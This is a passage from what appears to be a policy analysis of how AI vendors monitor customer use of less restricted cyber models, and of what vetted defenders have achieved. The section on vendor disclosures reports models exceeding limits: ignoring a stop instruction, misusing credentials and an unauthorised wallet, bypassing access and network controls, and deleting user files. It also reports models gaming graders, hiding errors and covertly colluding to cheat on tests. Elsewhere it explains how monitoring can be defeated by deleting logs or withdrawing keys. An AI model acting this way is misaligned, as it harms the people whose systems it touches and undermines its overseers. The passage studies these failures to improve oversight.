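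The testing firm has a harder choice if its client forbids it to share details of the network, because those details may be its only proof of innocence. It would have to ask the client for permission, probably in the middle of a job, while its access was suspended. Such a firm should agree with its clients in advance on what it may show a vendor during an appeal.

The vendor can't easily tell whether the records it receives are complete and unaltered, since the customer has held them all along. The vendor could keep a hash of each record when writing it, then recompute the hash if the customer later shared the record. This would show whether anyone had changed the record, without the vendor having to hold the content in the meantime. It wouldn't reveal records that the customer chose not to share. It also wouldn't work on a record from which the customer had removed names, unless the vendor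 had hashed each part of the record separately.

### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is honest and someone else is at fault. If a bank's API key is stolen, the bank wants to know, and its staff can check whether the engineer named on the key was at work that night. Alerts also work well when an employee is dishonest, as long as that employee doesn't handle them, or when an agent has exceeded its instructions. Anthropic designed EFS largely around cases like these.

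This arrangement works badly when the customer is a front for a criminal group. Alerts would warn the group that its methods had been detected, so it could change them. It could also tell Anthropic that every alert was a false alarm. The group would first have to pass vetting, and live classifiers could still block individual requests, but they would probably miss a slow attack.

PSP handles this case better because OpenAI receives a signal whatever the customer does, but that signal may not be enough. OpenAI would see perhaps a dozen severe alerts from one small security firm and could not read the evidence unless the firm agreed. It could ask the firm to explain, suspend it, or give notice that it was moving the firm to Safety Retention, under which staff can read flagged content. Any of these steps would warn a guilty firm. OpenAI may reasonably decide that stopping an attack early matters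 more than gathering evidence about it.

Separate storage also makes it harder to link attacks across customers. If a group uses keys stolen from two companies to attack the same hospital, each company's storage holds only part of the evidence. Anthropic's September announcement doesn't explain how EFS would compare the records of two unrelated companies. Software could do this by reading both stores, but each company would then have to accept that the same program had access to its records and the other company's.

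### Deleted records and withdrawn keys

A customer that controls its storage can delete the monitoring records in it. It might do so by accident or to save money. An intruder with an administrator's password might also delete them to hide an attack. Intruders often delete logs, so this is a realistic danger even for an honest company.

The company can reduce the risk of records being deleted by setting the storage to refuse deletions for a fixed period, which the large cloud providers allow. It can also keep the records in a separate account that its ordinary administrators can't open. The vendor can help by counting the records it writes. If it wrote 5,000 this month and its software finds only 3,200, it can tell that 1,800 are missing without knowing what they contained.

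Withdrawing a key has much the same effect as deleting all the records, except that the customer can reverse it. Until the customer restores the key, neither the monitoring software nor the customer's own investigators can read the records. A customer might withdraw a key because it thinks an intruder has broken into the vendor, but an attacker might also do it to stop the monitoring just before the last step of an attack.

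The vendor can't tell these apart at the time, and the safe response to both is to stop serving the less restricted model until monitoring works again. That would be hard on an honest security team in the middle of an emergency. A gentler response would be to move the customer to the public version, with its ordinary safeguards, so the team could keep reviewing code and writing patches. Neither company's announcement covers what happens when records or keys disappear, so a customer should find out before relying on the model and test the answer by withdrawing a key when there is no emergency.

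## Learning from unexpected behaviour without taking customers' data

When customers hold the monitoring records, a vendor's staff may see little more than a short alert. An alert can be enough to stop an attacker, but staff can rarely tell from it why a model did something nobody asked for. Vendors need to know why because every other customer is using the same model.

### Three uses of telemetry

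Vendors use telemetry to stop misuse, to diagnose faults and to train better models.

Stopping misuse takes the least information. The vendor has to know which account is responsible, what kind of activity is involved and how serious it looks. A safety signal is often enough, and the customer can appeal if the vendor gets it wrong.

To diagnose a fault, engineers need to know, in order, what instructions the model had, what it could see, and what it did next. An alert such as "unauthorised scanning, high severity" gives only the outcome, which many different faults could produce.

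Training a model to handle a situation better usually takes many examples of it, a judgement about the right response in each, and permission to use them. Since March 2023, OpenAI hasn't trained on API customers' data unless they opted in. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. So a vendor may hold a complete record of a fault and still not be free to train on it. Its engineers could write their own examples of the same situation, but they would first have to understand what went wrong.

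### An agent that keeps scanning

In its August announcement of Private Safety Processing (PSP), OpenAI gave an example of a risk that develops during a long task: an agent carries on after its user tells it to stop. Suppose this happens one night when the booking-software company is scanning a clinic's servers with the clinic's permission. At 2:10 the clinic calls to say its appointment system has slowed down. The engineer on duty tells the agent to stop, but the scanning continues for another six minutes.

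There are at least four possible causes:

- **Delayed message.** The company's own program held the instruction back until the agent had finished its current step.
- **Runaway tool.** The model stopped, but a scanner it had already started kept running in the background.
- **Lost instruction.** The conversation had grown so long that software condensed it, and the summary left out the instruction to stop.
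- **Disobedience.** The model read the instruction and finished the job anyway.

The company can fix a delayed message or a runaway tool itself, but only the vendor can correct disobedience, which is a fault in the model. A lost instruction could be the company's problem or the vendor's, depending on whose software wrote the summary. Models can also lose track of instructions without any summary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember helped keep them aligned for longer.

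All four causes could set off the same alert. What the vendor could learn beyond that depends on the data arrangement:

| Arrangement | What the vendor receives | Could it reproduce the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 30-day retention | Everything the agent sent to the model, and the model's replies | Perhaps, if someone notices the run and can imitate the clinic's servers |
| Zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring | Labels from checks on single exchanges | No |
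| Zero data retention with PSP | A category and a severity | Only if the company shares its records |
| Private Retention with PSP | A category and a severity, plus encrypted records that staff normally can't read | Not by its staff; software might be able to replay the run |
| Safety Retention | The exchanges that classifiers flag, which staff may read | In part, if classifiers flagged the right exchanges |
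| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) | At least what the company reports back | Only if the company shares its records |

An engineer could probably identify the cause from an ordinary log. If the company's program delayed the message, the prompts sent during those six minutes would not include it. If a tool kept running by itself, the log would contain no new tool calls after the message. If software lost the instruction, the log would contain a summary that left it out. If the model disobeyed, the log would contain the instruction followed by new tool calls.

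But someone has to look at the log first, and a monitoring system may not flag six more minutes of scanning, because the booking company's agent scans servers regularly. Checks on single exchanges may also miss the problem. An agent resends much of the conversation with each request, so a classifier could in principle detect the instruction to stop, but one built to detect attacks is unlikely to be designed to check for it.

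### How many runs a vendor has to examine

Rare faults are hard to find even when a vendor may read the records. Suppose the agent ignores an instruction to stop in one of every 100,000 runs, and customers make a million runs a month. The fault then occurs about ten times a month. If the vendor examines a random 2% of runs, or 20,000, the chance that the sample contains at least one case is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%

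Larger samples do better:

| Share of runs examined | Number of runs | Chance of including the fault at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 18% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 63% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 95% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% |

As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once is three divided by the fault's rate. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs, that is 300,000 runs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, applied the same arithmetic to a sample of 100,000 conversations, which had a 95% chance of including a fault only if the fault occurred at least about three times in 100,000 conversations.

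These are only the chances that the sample includes the right record, which the vendor must still recognise. If its software recognises the fault only half the time, the vendor has about a 10% chance of finding it in a 2% sample. Even then, one case is seldom enough to work out what triggers a fault. Sampling 2% for a year would raise the chance of including at least one case to 91%, but the vendor might well have replaced the model by then.

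Customers have even less chance of spotting a pattern. A company that makes 5,000 runs a month would see this fault about once every 20 months and could reasonably dismiss it as a fluke. Records of the other nine or so cases each month would be in other companies' storage.

### The bias in flagged records

Vendors can keep only the runs that a monitoring system flags, rather than a random sample. This uses storage efficiently but gives a distorted picture of the model's faults.

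Suppose an agent scans a stranger's server in 100 runs, and in another 100 it keeps scanning a permitted server after an instruction to stop. The monitor flags 90 of the first group but only five of the second, because scanning a permitted server looks normal. An engineer who reads the flagged runs will think the first fault is 18 times as common as the second, when they are equally common. If a new version then makes the same mistakes in less obvious ways, the number of flags will fall and the model will seem to have improved.

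The engineer also needs some uneventful runs to compare with the flagged ones. If every flagged run lasted more than four hours, long sessions might be the cause, or the company's agents might always work for that long.

OpenAI keeps a sample of unflagged requests as well as the flagged ones, which helps with both problems. If the sample is a random 2% of unflagged runs, each sampled run represents 50. In the example, 95 runs with the stopping fault went unflagged, so the sample should include about two of them. Estimates made this way are correct on average, but there is a 15% chance that the sample includes none of the 95, so one month's estimate could be badly wrong.

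### When vendors could read everything

Vendors keep complete records of their own tests, where they have no customers' privacy to protect. Their 2026 disclosures are therefore a good guide to how quickly they find faults when they have all the data.

OpenAI began publishing reports under a new disclosure framework in September. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, writes that the first six described unreleased models that misbehaved in training and evaluation, for example by hiding errors and misusing credentials. By mid-October OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

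In one case, on 26 June, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. Its written reasoning included a question about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found the payment in September. In another case, a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers as correct. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has argued that a scoring system that misses cheating rewards it, which makes cheating more likely next time.

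The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a group of OpenAI models that used a secret message board throughout May and June to swap ideas for cheating on security tests. Staff didn't notice for weeks, though the exchanges were happening on the company's own systems. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for misalignment to all evaluation runs and all reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

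Anthropic's three incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations during tests, came to light in a similar way. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and had identified all three by the next day. It had therefore held some of the evidence for about three months before it knew what to look for.

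Only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed were involved, or about one in 23,500. A random 2% sample would have had an 11% chance of including at least one of the six. Anthropic found them because it searched every run specifically for signs that a model had reached the internet.

In July, OpenAI described faults it had found while internally using an unreleased model designed to work alone for long periods. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its network access, then posted the results on GitHub. Because OpenAI had limited and monitored the model's use, it could pause access and fix the problem.

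There is much less public evidence about customers' use. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, describes GPT-5.6 Sol deleting users' files and entire databases without their consent. Users would easily notice such a loss, but six extra minutes of scanning might go unreported. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. The catalogue is useful for studying what can go wrong, but not how often, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

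The shortage of customer cases doesn't mean that agents behave better for customers. Customers' agents normally keep more safeguards than models under test, which should prevent some incidents. But vendors also see less of what those agents do, and Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment in training, evaluation or deployment.

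### What customers can choose to share

The simplest way for vendors to learn more is to ask customers for permission to study their data. OpenAI already does useful research on ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that look for conversations in which the user becomes unhappy, then work out whether the model caused it. In such conversations, the model was roughly twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its behaviour. In one, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only certain cells. The mistake became apparent only when the user complained about the lost data.

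A security agent working overnight often has no user present to complain, so this method would probably miss many of its faults. Asking for consent also biases the sample, because penetration testers with confidential clients are among the people least likely to share conversations. The vendor would therefore learn mostly about other kinds of work.

Evidence from one group of users can be a poor guide to another. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether old public chats could stand in for OpenAI's private data. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024, and had newer models write the final reply in each. They then compared the rate of each fault with its actual rate. The predictions were surprisingly good for ordinary conversation, but for the six kinds of fault most closely connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for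 the other kinds.

OpenAI lets approved customers set data retention separately for each project. The booking company could keep zero data retention for work on clinics' servers and allow ordinary logs for a practice network it built itself. OpenAI could then study the agent's behaviour on the practice network, though it would miss any fault that appears only on a real network.

Vendors also receive records when customers appeal or choose to support an abuse investigation. These will mostly come from people the vendor wrongly suspected, so they are good evidence of false alarms. They are much weaker evidence of a model doing too much, since a company that never received an alert has nothing to appeal. Customers also choose which records to send, and may leave out the part that explains the fault.

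Partners and customers can report faults directly, and they can often do so without revealing anything sensitive. The booking company might send this:

- The model's version and the settings it used.
- The instruction to stop arrived at step 212, and nine new tool calls followed it.
- Software had condensed the conversation at step 215, and the summary didn't mention the instruction.
- The company has seen this once in about 5,000 runs.

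The report contains no code, server names or exploits, yet it largely rules out a delayed message or a runaway tool. It leaves some doubt about whether the model lost the instruction when the software condensed the conversation or had already ignored it. The company could settle this by counting the tool calls between steps 212 and 215.

However, people can't report what they haven't noticed. When Anthropic tried to contact the organisations its models had broken into, it reached two, and neither had detected the intrusion.

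A trusted outsider could read records that the vendor is not allowed to see. Anthropic has discussed with METR an independent review that would include access to all the transcripts of Anthropic's incidents. A customer could make a similar arrangement with an investigator who signs a confidentiality agreement and tells the vendor only the cause. This would protect the customer's secrets fairly well, but it would be slow and expensive, so it suits serious incidents better than everyday faults.

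### Redaction

Customers could also remove the sensitive parts of a trace before sharing it. In April, OpenAI released a free tool for this called Privacy Filter. It is a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop, so the unredacted text never has to leave the customer's machine. It marks eight kinds of information, including people's names, private addresses, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords and API keys. OpenAI says it uses a version of the tool in its own privacy work.

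The results vary a lot with the text. In its model card, OpenAI (2026) gives figures for recall, the share of sensitive text that the tool found, and precision, the share of marked text that really was sensitive:

| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark of artificial personal data | 98% | 94% |
| Passwords and keys in computer code | 97% | 75% |
| Medical and legal questions, before extra training | 80% | 41% |
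| The same questions, after training on a tenth of the examples | 96% | 96% |
| Secrets in short sentences, with a clue just before them | 71% | 99% |
| Secrets with no clue around them | 36% | 100% |

A security trace probably resembles computer code most closely, and the tool's unrounded recall on code was 96.5%. If a trace contains 20 passwords and keys, and the tool finds each one with that probability, it has about a 49% chance (0.965²⁰) of finding all 20. This estimate is rough, because the recall figure is for fragments of text rather than whole passwords and misses may not be independent. Even so, a person at the company should check the tool's output before sending it.

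A quarter of what the tool removes from code isn't secret and might have helped the vendor's engineers to explain the fault. According to the model card, the tool may mistake harmless strings such as hashes for secrets. If it also replaces every server's address with the same placeholder, an engineer can't tell whether the agent went on scanning one server or moved to another. Consistent labels such as "server A" and "server B" would solve this, but would reveal a little about the network's layout.

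The tool also has no category for an unpatched flaw. It could remove every name, address and password from the booking company's trace and still leave a complete explanation of how to break into the upload form. Security teams would have to cut that part out by hand, or wait until users had installed a patch before sharing the trace. Anthropic faced a similar problem with its own incidents. It planned to publish a lightly redacted transcript of one, but held back the others to protect the organisations affected.

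### Summaries and counts

A vendor that only needs to know which faults are common may not need individual traces. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for finding common patterns across conversations. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group while leaving out private details. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size, so that no description is based on just one or two people. Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. Sheahan's method at OpenAI includes a similar step, in which AI judges group the faults they have found and summarise the patterns.

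Summaries lose rare events and the order in which things happened. If each group had to contain at least 50 conversations, the ten cases of the stopping fault each month would never appear. A larger group might get the description "agents continue work after users cancel it", which would alert the vendor to the fault but wouldn't show whether the cancellation was delayed, lost or ignored. Software also has to read the original conversations to summarise them, so customers who hold their own records would have to let it run in their storage.

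A small group's description might still give a customer away, particularly to someone who already knows a lot about the company. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on this risk. The vendor adds random noise to a result so that it would be almost as likely if any one customer's data were missing. For every possible result:

probability with the customer's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

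The same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. One customer's data can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1.

Suppose ten customers ran into the stopping fault this month and each adds at most one to the count. A standard method adds noise to that count with a typical size of about 1.4 divided by ε. At ε = 1, the published count would usually fall between 8 and 12, so the vendor could see that the problem was real. At ε = 0.1, the noise would typically be about 14, and the vendor couldn't distinguish ten customers from none.

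The protection also weakens as the vendor asks more questions. By the simplest accounting, twelve monthly counts at ε = 1 add up to ε = 12 for the year, a very weak guarantee. Differential privacy works best for a few planned questions about many customers. A programme with 2,000 members can use it to learn that a fault is spreading, but not why one agent kept scanning.

### Rebuilding the fault

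Once a vendor knows roughly what happened, its engineers can try to reproduce it on their own machines. They could build an imitation clinic network, start the agent, tell it to stop and see what it does. They would need none of the customer's data, and could train on the results.

Making the imitation realistic is difficult. OpenAI has worked on this problem while developing a way to predict a new model's faults by having it answer old conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, after removing identifying information. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

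Agents are harder to replay because each step depends on files and servers that may have changed since. Letting an untested model act on live systems would also risk the very harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model invent the result of each tool call, using about 120,000 runs from its own staff. It then asked a judge to pick the real run from a pair. At first, the judge mistook the imitation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had four kinds of help:

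- the original run
- the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

Security customers are least willing to share these things. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, found that each kind of help it tested improved realism by itself, so sharing only some of them is still useful. But predictions can be misleading when the test environment is a poor imitation of the real one. In the chat tests, which didn't use this simulator, one fault was using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The method predicted that this would occur 1.7 times in 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one.

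Even with perfect records, a fault may not recur when engineers replay it. When OpenAI replayed its long-running model's misbehaviour, it cautioned that the model might not repeat the same action, because the model's behaviour is partly random and the rebuilt environment was imperfect. Vendors can allow for the randomness by repeating the test many times. Suppose the booking company's report leads engineers to test long, condensed conversations, and the fault occurs in one in 100 of those rather than one in 100,000 ordinary runs. About 300 attempts would then give them a 95% chance of seeing it.

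The engineers still won't know whether they have found the customer's fault or another one with the same symptom. Training the model to obey instructions that survive a summary won't help a company whose software deletes those instructions. When OpenAI improved its long-running model's performance on tests based on real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. This is some evidence that rebuilt tests are worth the trouble, although OpenAI had full records of those incidents.

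Vendors could also send customers a test to run on their own data. The booking company already holds the trace, so it could run the vendor's next model on it inside its own storage and tell the vendor only whether the agent stopped. This would show whether a fix worked on the original case without revealing the case. The company would have to pay for the computing and trust the test software, and the vendor would learn very little from a failure.

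### Disputes over unpublished work

Some customers worry less about leaks than about the vendor using their ideas. Two disputes in science raised this concern in 2026, and both vendors denied using customers' ideas.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months. OpenAI denied having seen the work and said Buckmaster's prompts to the tool couldn't have influenced its model, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026).

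The same month, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

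Neither dispute has produced public evidence that a vendor used a customer's prompts. Researchers often reach the same result independently, and news of unpublished work can spread by word of mouth. But outsiders can't easily check the denials, because only the vendor knows who opened which records and what went into training. A vendor that never kept the prompts can deny using them more convincingly, so vendors too have a reason to prefer that customers hold the records.

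Security teams could easily end up in a similar dispute. Suppose the booking company uses a vendor's model to find a flaw in a popular open-source library, and the vendor's own scanner reports the same flaw a week later. The vendor may well have found it independently, since both used much the same model on the same public code. The company can protect its claim to the discovery by publishing a cryptographic hash of its findings the day it makes them, as Anthropic does for unpatched flaws it has found. But the hash wouldn't show how the vendor learned of the flaw.

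## What defenders have gained so far

The most complete results of vetted access come from Project Glasswing, though most of the figures are Anthropic's own. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic reported that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Most partners had been using Mythos Preview for about a month, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before.

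Anthropic didn't say who had rated the severity of these flaws or how many the partners had fixed. It had good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but publishing the number fixed would have endangered nobody. *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by the German technology site KIberblick, points out that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

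Results for particular pieces of software are easier to judge:

| Software | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's most important systems | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical | Anthropic, citing Cloudflare |
| Firefox 150 | 271 flaws found and fixed | Mozilla, which makes Firefox |
| A Palo Alto Networks release | Over five times as many patches as usual | Anthropic |
| curl | One low-severity flaw | curl's lead developer |
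| V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | Two unknown flaws that an attacker could combine | OpenAI |

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Cyber found the V8 flaws in testing. Google later fixed one of them, which is listed in a public catalogue of flaws as CVE-2026-15903 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*). Google's fix is good independent evidence that the flaw was real. The two flaws show that the model can do such work, but we can't tell how reliably without knowing how many attempts it made.

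### From candidate to patch

Outsiders can follow Anthropic's work on open-source software much more closely. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what its models have found and what happened next. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded some of its first figures in May, which makes it possible to measure progress:

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
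|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by people | 1,752, all rated high or critical by the model | 6,376, of any severity |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596, in 281 projects | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Known to have a patch | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12% of those reported) |

Most of the reviewers work for six outside security firms that Anthropic engaged. They reproduce each flaw, judge whether it is real and how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainer. Their 94.2% figure covers only the 17% of candidates they had reviewed. The figure also includes flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it doesn't measure how many reports were useful.

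Severity ratings depend heavily on who assigns them. In May, the reviewers agreed with 62% of Mythos Preview's high or critical ratings. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 candidates the model had rated that way and expected nearly 3,900 to be confirmed. KIberblick cites a later comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If Glasswing's partners relied on the model's ratings, their count of 10,000 may be inflated by a similar amount.

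The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled between May and November, but the number without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to 4,458. Anthropic sent maintainers between six and seven new reports for every new patch.

In May, Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because software makers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. By 2 November, maintainers had had the first 1,596 reports for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known fix. The true share may be a little lower, because some reports were duplicates and some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

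### A dispute over the count

The security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in the same records, 15 of them since early September, and called the result "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). KIberblick checked the figures and found that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, though it is still only an eighth of the flaws reported.

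VulnCheck also noticed that the number of duplicates in the ledger had risen from two to more than 1,600 since September. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry for the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase doesn't support VulnCheck's interpretation that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic removed these duplicates from its November totals, but many had already gone to maintainers, who therefore received more reports than the totals show.

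An independent count by VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published this year, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck concludes that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them. Choosing between these explanations requires an estimate of how many of the flaws attackers would have found on their own.

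### Where repairs get stuck

Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It also wrote an exploit that forged certificates, the digital documents with which a website proves its identity. An attacker could have used the exploit to run a fake bank website that looked genuine. A patch was available by late May, but a device stays exposed until its manufacturer includes the new wolfSSL in an update and the owner installs it.

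A finding like this has to go through triage, disclosure, patching and installation. Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step", and it has confirmed many flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report. It has partly eased this bottleneck by sending reports straight to maintainers without an outside check. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone out this way, some because maintainers had asked for them. Skipping triage speeds up disclosure, but the maintainer then has to do the checking.

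Once maintainers know about a flaw, the bottleneck is writing and releasing the patch. Maintainers had responded to 71% of the reports by November and patched 12%. Anthropic wrote in May that high or critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

A patch can also exist without reaching everyone who needs it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses what Nisimi calls "backport gaps", where developers have fixed a flaw in a project's main code but not in a released version. If the booking-software company uses an older release of the two volunteers' compression library, its software could still have the flaw months after the volunteers fixed it in the main code. The clinic then has to wait for the company's update as well.

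Delays in updating are more dangerous now because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, which leaves less time to update.

Whether releasing a patch lowers the average user's risk depends on how many people install it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of discovering a hidden flaw this year, but a 50% chance of exploiting it once a patch reveals it. Releasing the patch lowers the average risk only if fewer than 4% of users fail to install it in time (0.5 × 4% = 2%). If AI raises the attackers' chance of finding the flaw without the patch to 30%, releasing it lowers the average risk as long as fewer than 60% fail to install it in time. The case for finding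 and fixing old flaws therefore gets stronger as attackers' models improve, although releasing a patch still raises the risk for people who don't install it.

### What maintainers say

Several open-source maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to slow down. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from other people.

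The best-documented case is Stenberg's project, curl. In May, Stenberg described spending hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos. Only one turned out to be a vulnerability, and it was minor. SecurityWeek reported that experts disagreed over whether the model had failed or curl was already in very good shape.

Later results for curl were no better. According to VulnCheck, the project decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to judge the other nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

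Curl's 19 rejections are consistent with the 94.2% confirmation rate, because Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sends many findings without an outside review. Curl is also one unusually well-examined project. But the difference shows how much work triage saves. Suppose the two volunteers who maintain the compression library can spare ten hours a week between them, and each report takes four hours to check. Ten unreviewed reports would take them a month. If 24% were real, as with the 25 that curl has judged, the volunteers would spend that month identifying two or three flaws before they could start fixing them.

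Sending fewer, carefully checked reports may work better. KIberblick runs an AI-assisted search for flaws and has reported 120 in 15 projects, each with evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It says projects have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small and KIberblick is promoting its own service, but the result fits with maintainers' complaints about the quality of reports.

Vendors have responded mainly with money and computing. In May, Anthropic formed a partnership with Alpha-Omega, one of the groups it had funded in April, to help maintainers process reports. In August it set up a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their projects, SecurityWeek reported. TNW (2026) lists three uses for the grants: patching live flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches, and designing software that rules out whole types of attack.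 Because the grants are credits, they don't pay volunteers to review the patches a model drafts.

Other companies are taking on repairs too. In October, *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) described the work of Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM. That total of 400, alongside Anthropic's figure of 629, suggests that extra help with patching may now be more useful than another scanner.

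### What public models would have found

The head-start argument depends on how much more defenders could do with a restricted model than with a public one. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with the restricted Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with the public Claude Opus 4.6.

That is a very large difference, but the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment. The two versions contained different code, and Mozilla's engineers had more experience with AI tools by the second search. They may also have spent more time and computing power on it. A fair test would give two similar teams the same code and budget, but one would use a public model and the other a restricted one. Neither Anthropic's May report nor its dashboard includes such a test. The dashboard also combines findings from Mythos and other Claude models,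 so its 629 patches can't all count as benefits of restricted access.

In February, Anthropic said Opus 4.6, a public model, had already found over 500 flaws in open-source software, some of them decades old. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

Defenders have also patched many flaws with the help of public models. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, customers used it with the public Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that companies were fixing their own code, while most open-source projects rely on volunteers. A team with paid engineers working on its own code may therefore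 benefit more from an ordinary model than an overloaded volunteer would from the best one.

### How long the lead lasted

One measure of defenders' lead over attackers is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on long attacks.

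In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3, and announced that it would publish the weights within days. The British and American government testers examined it together in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
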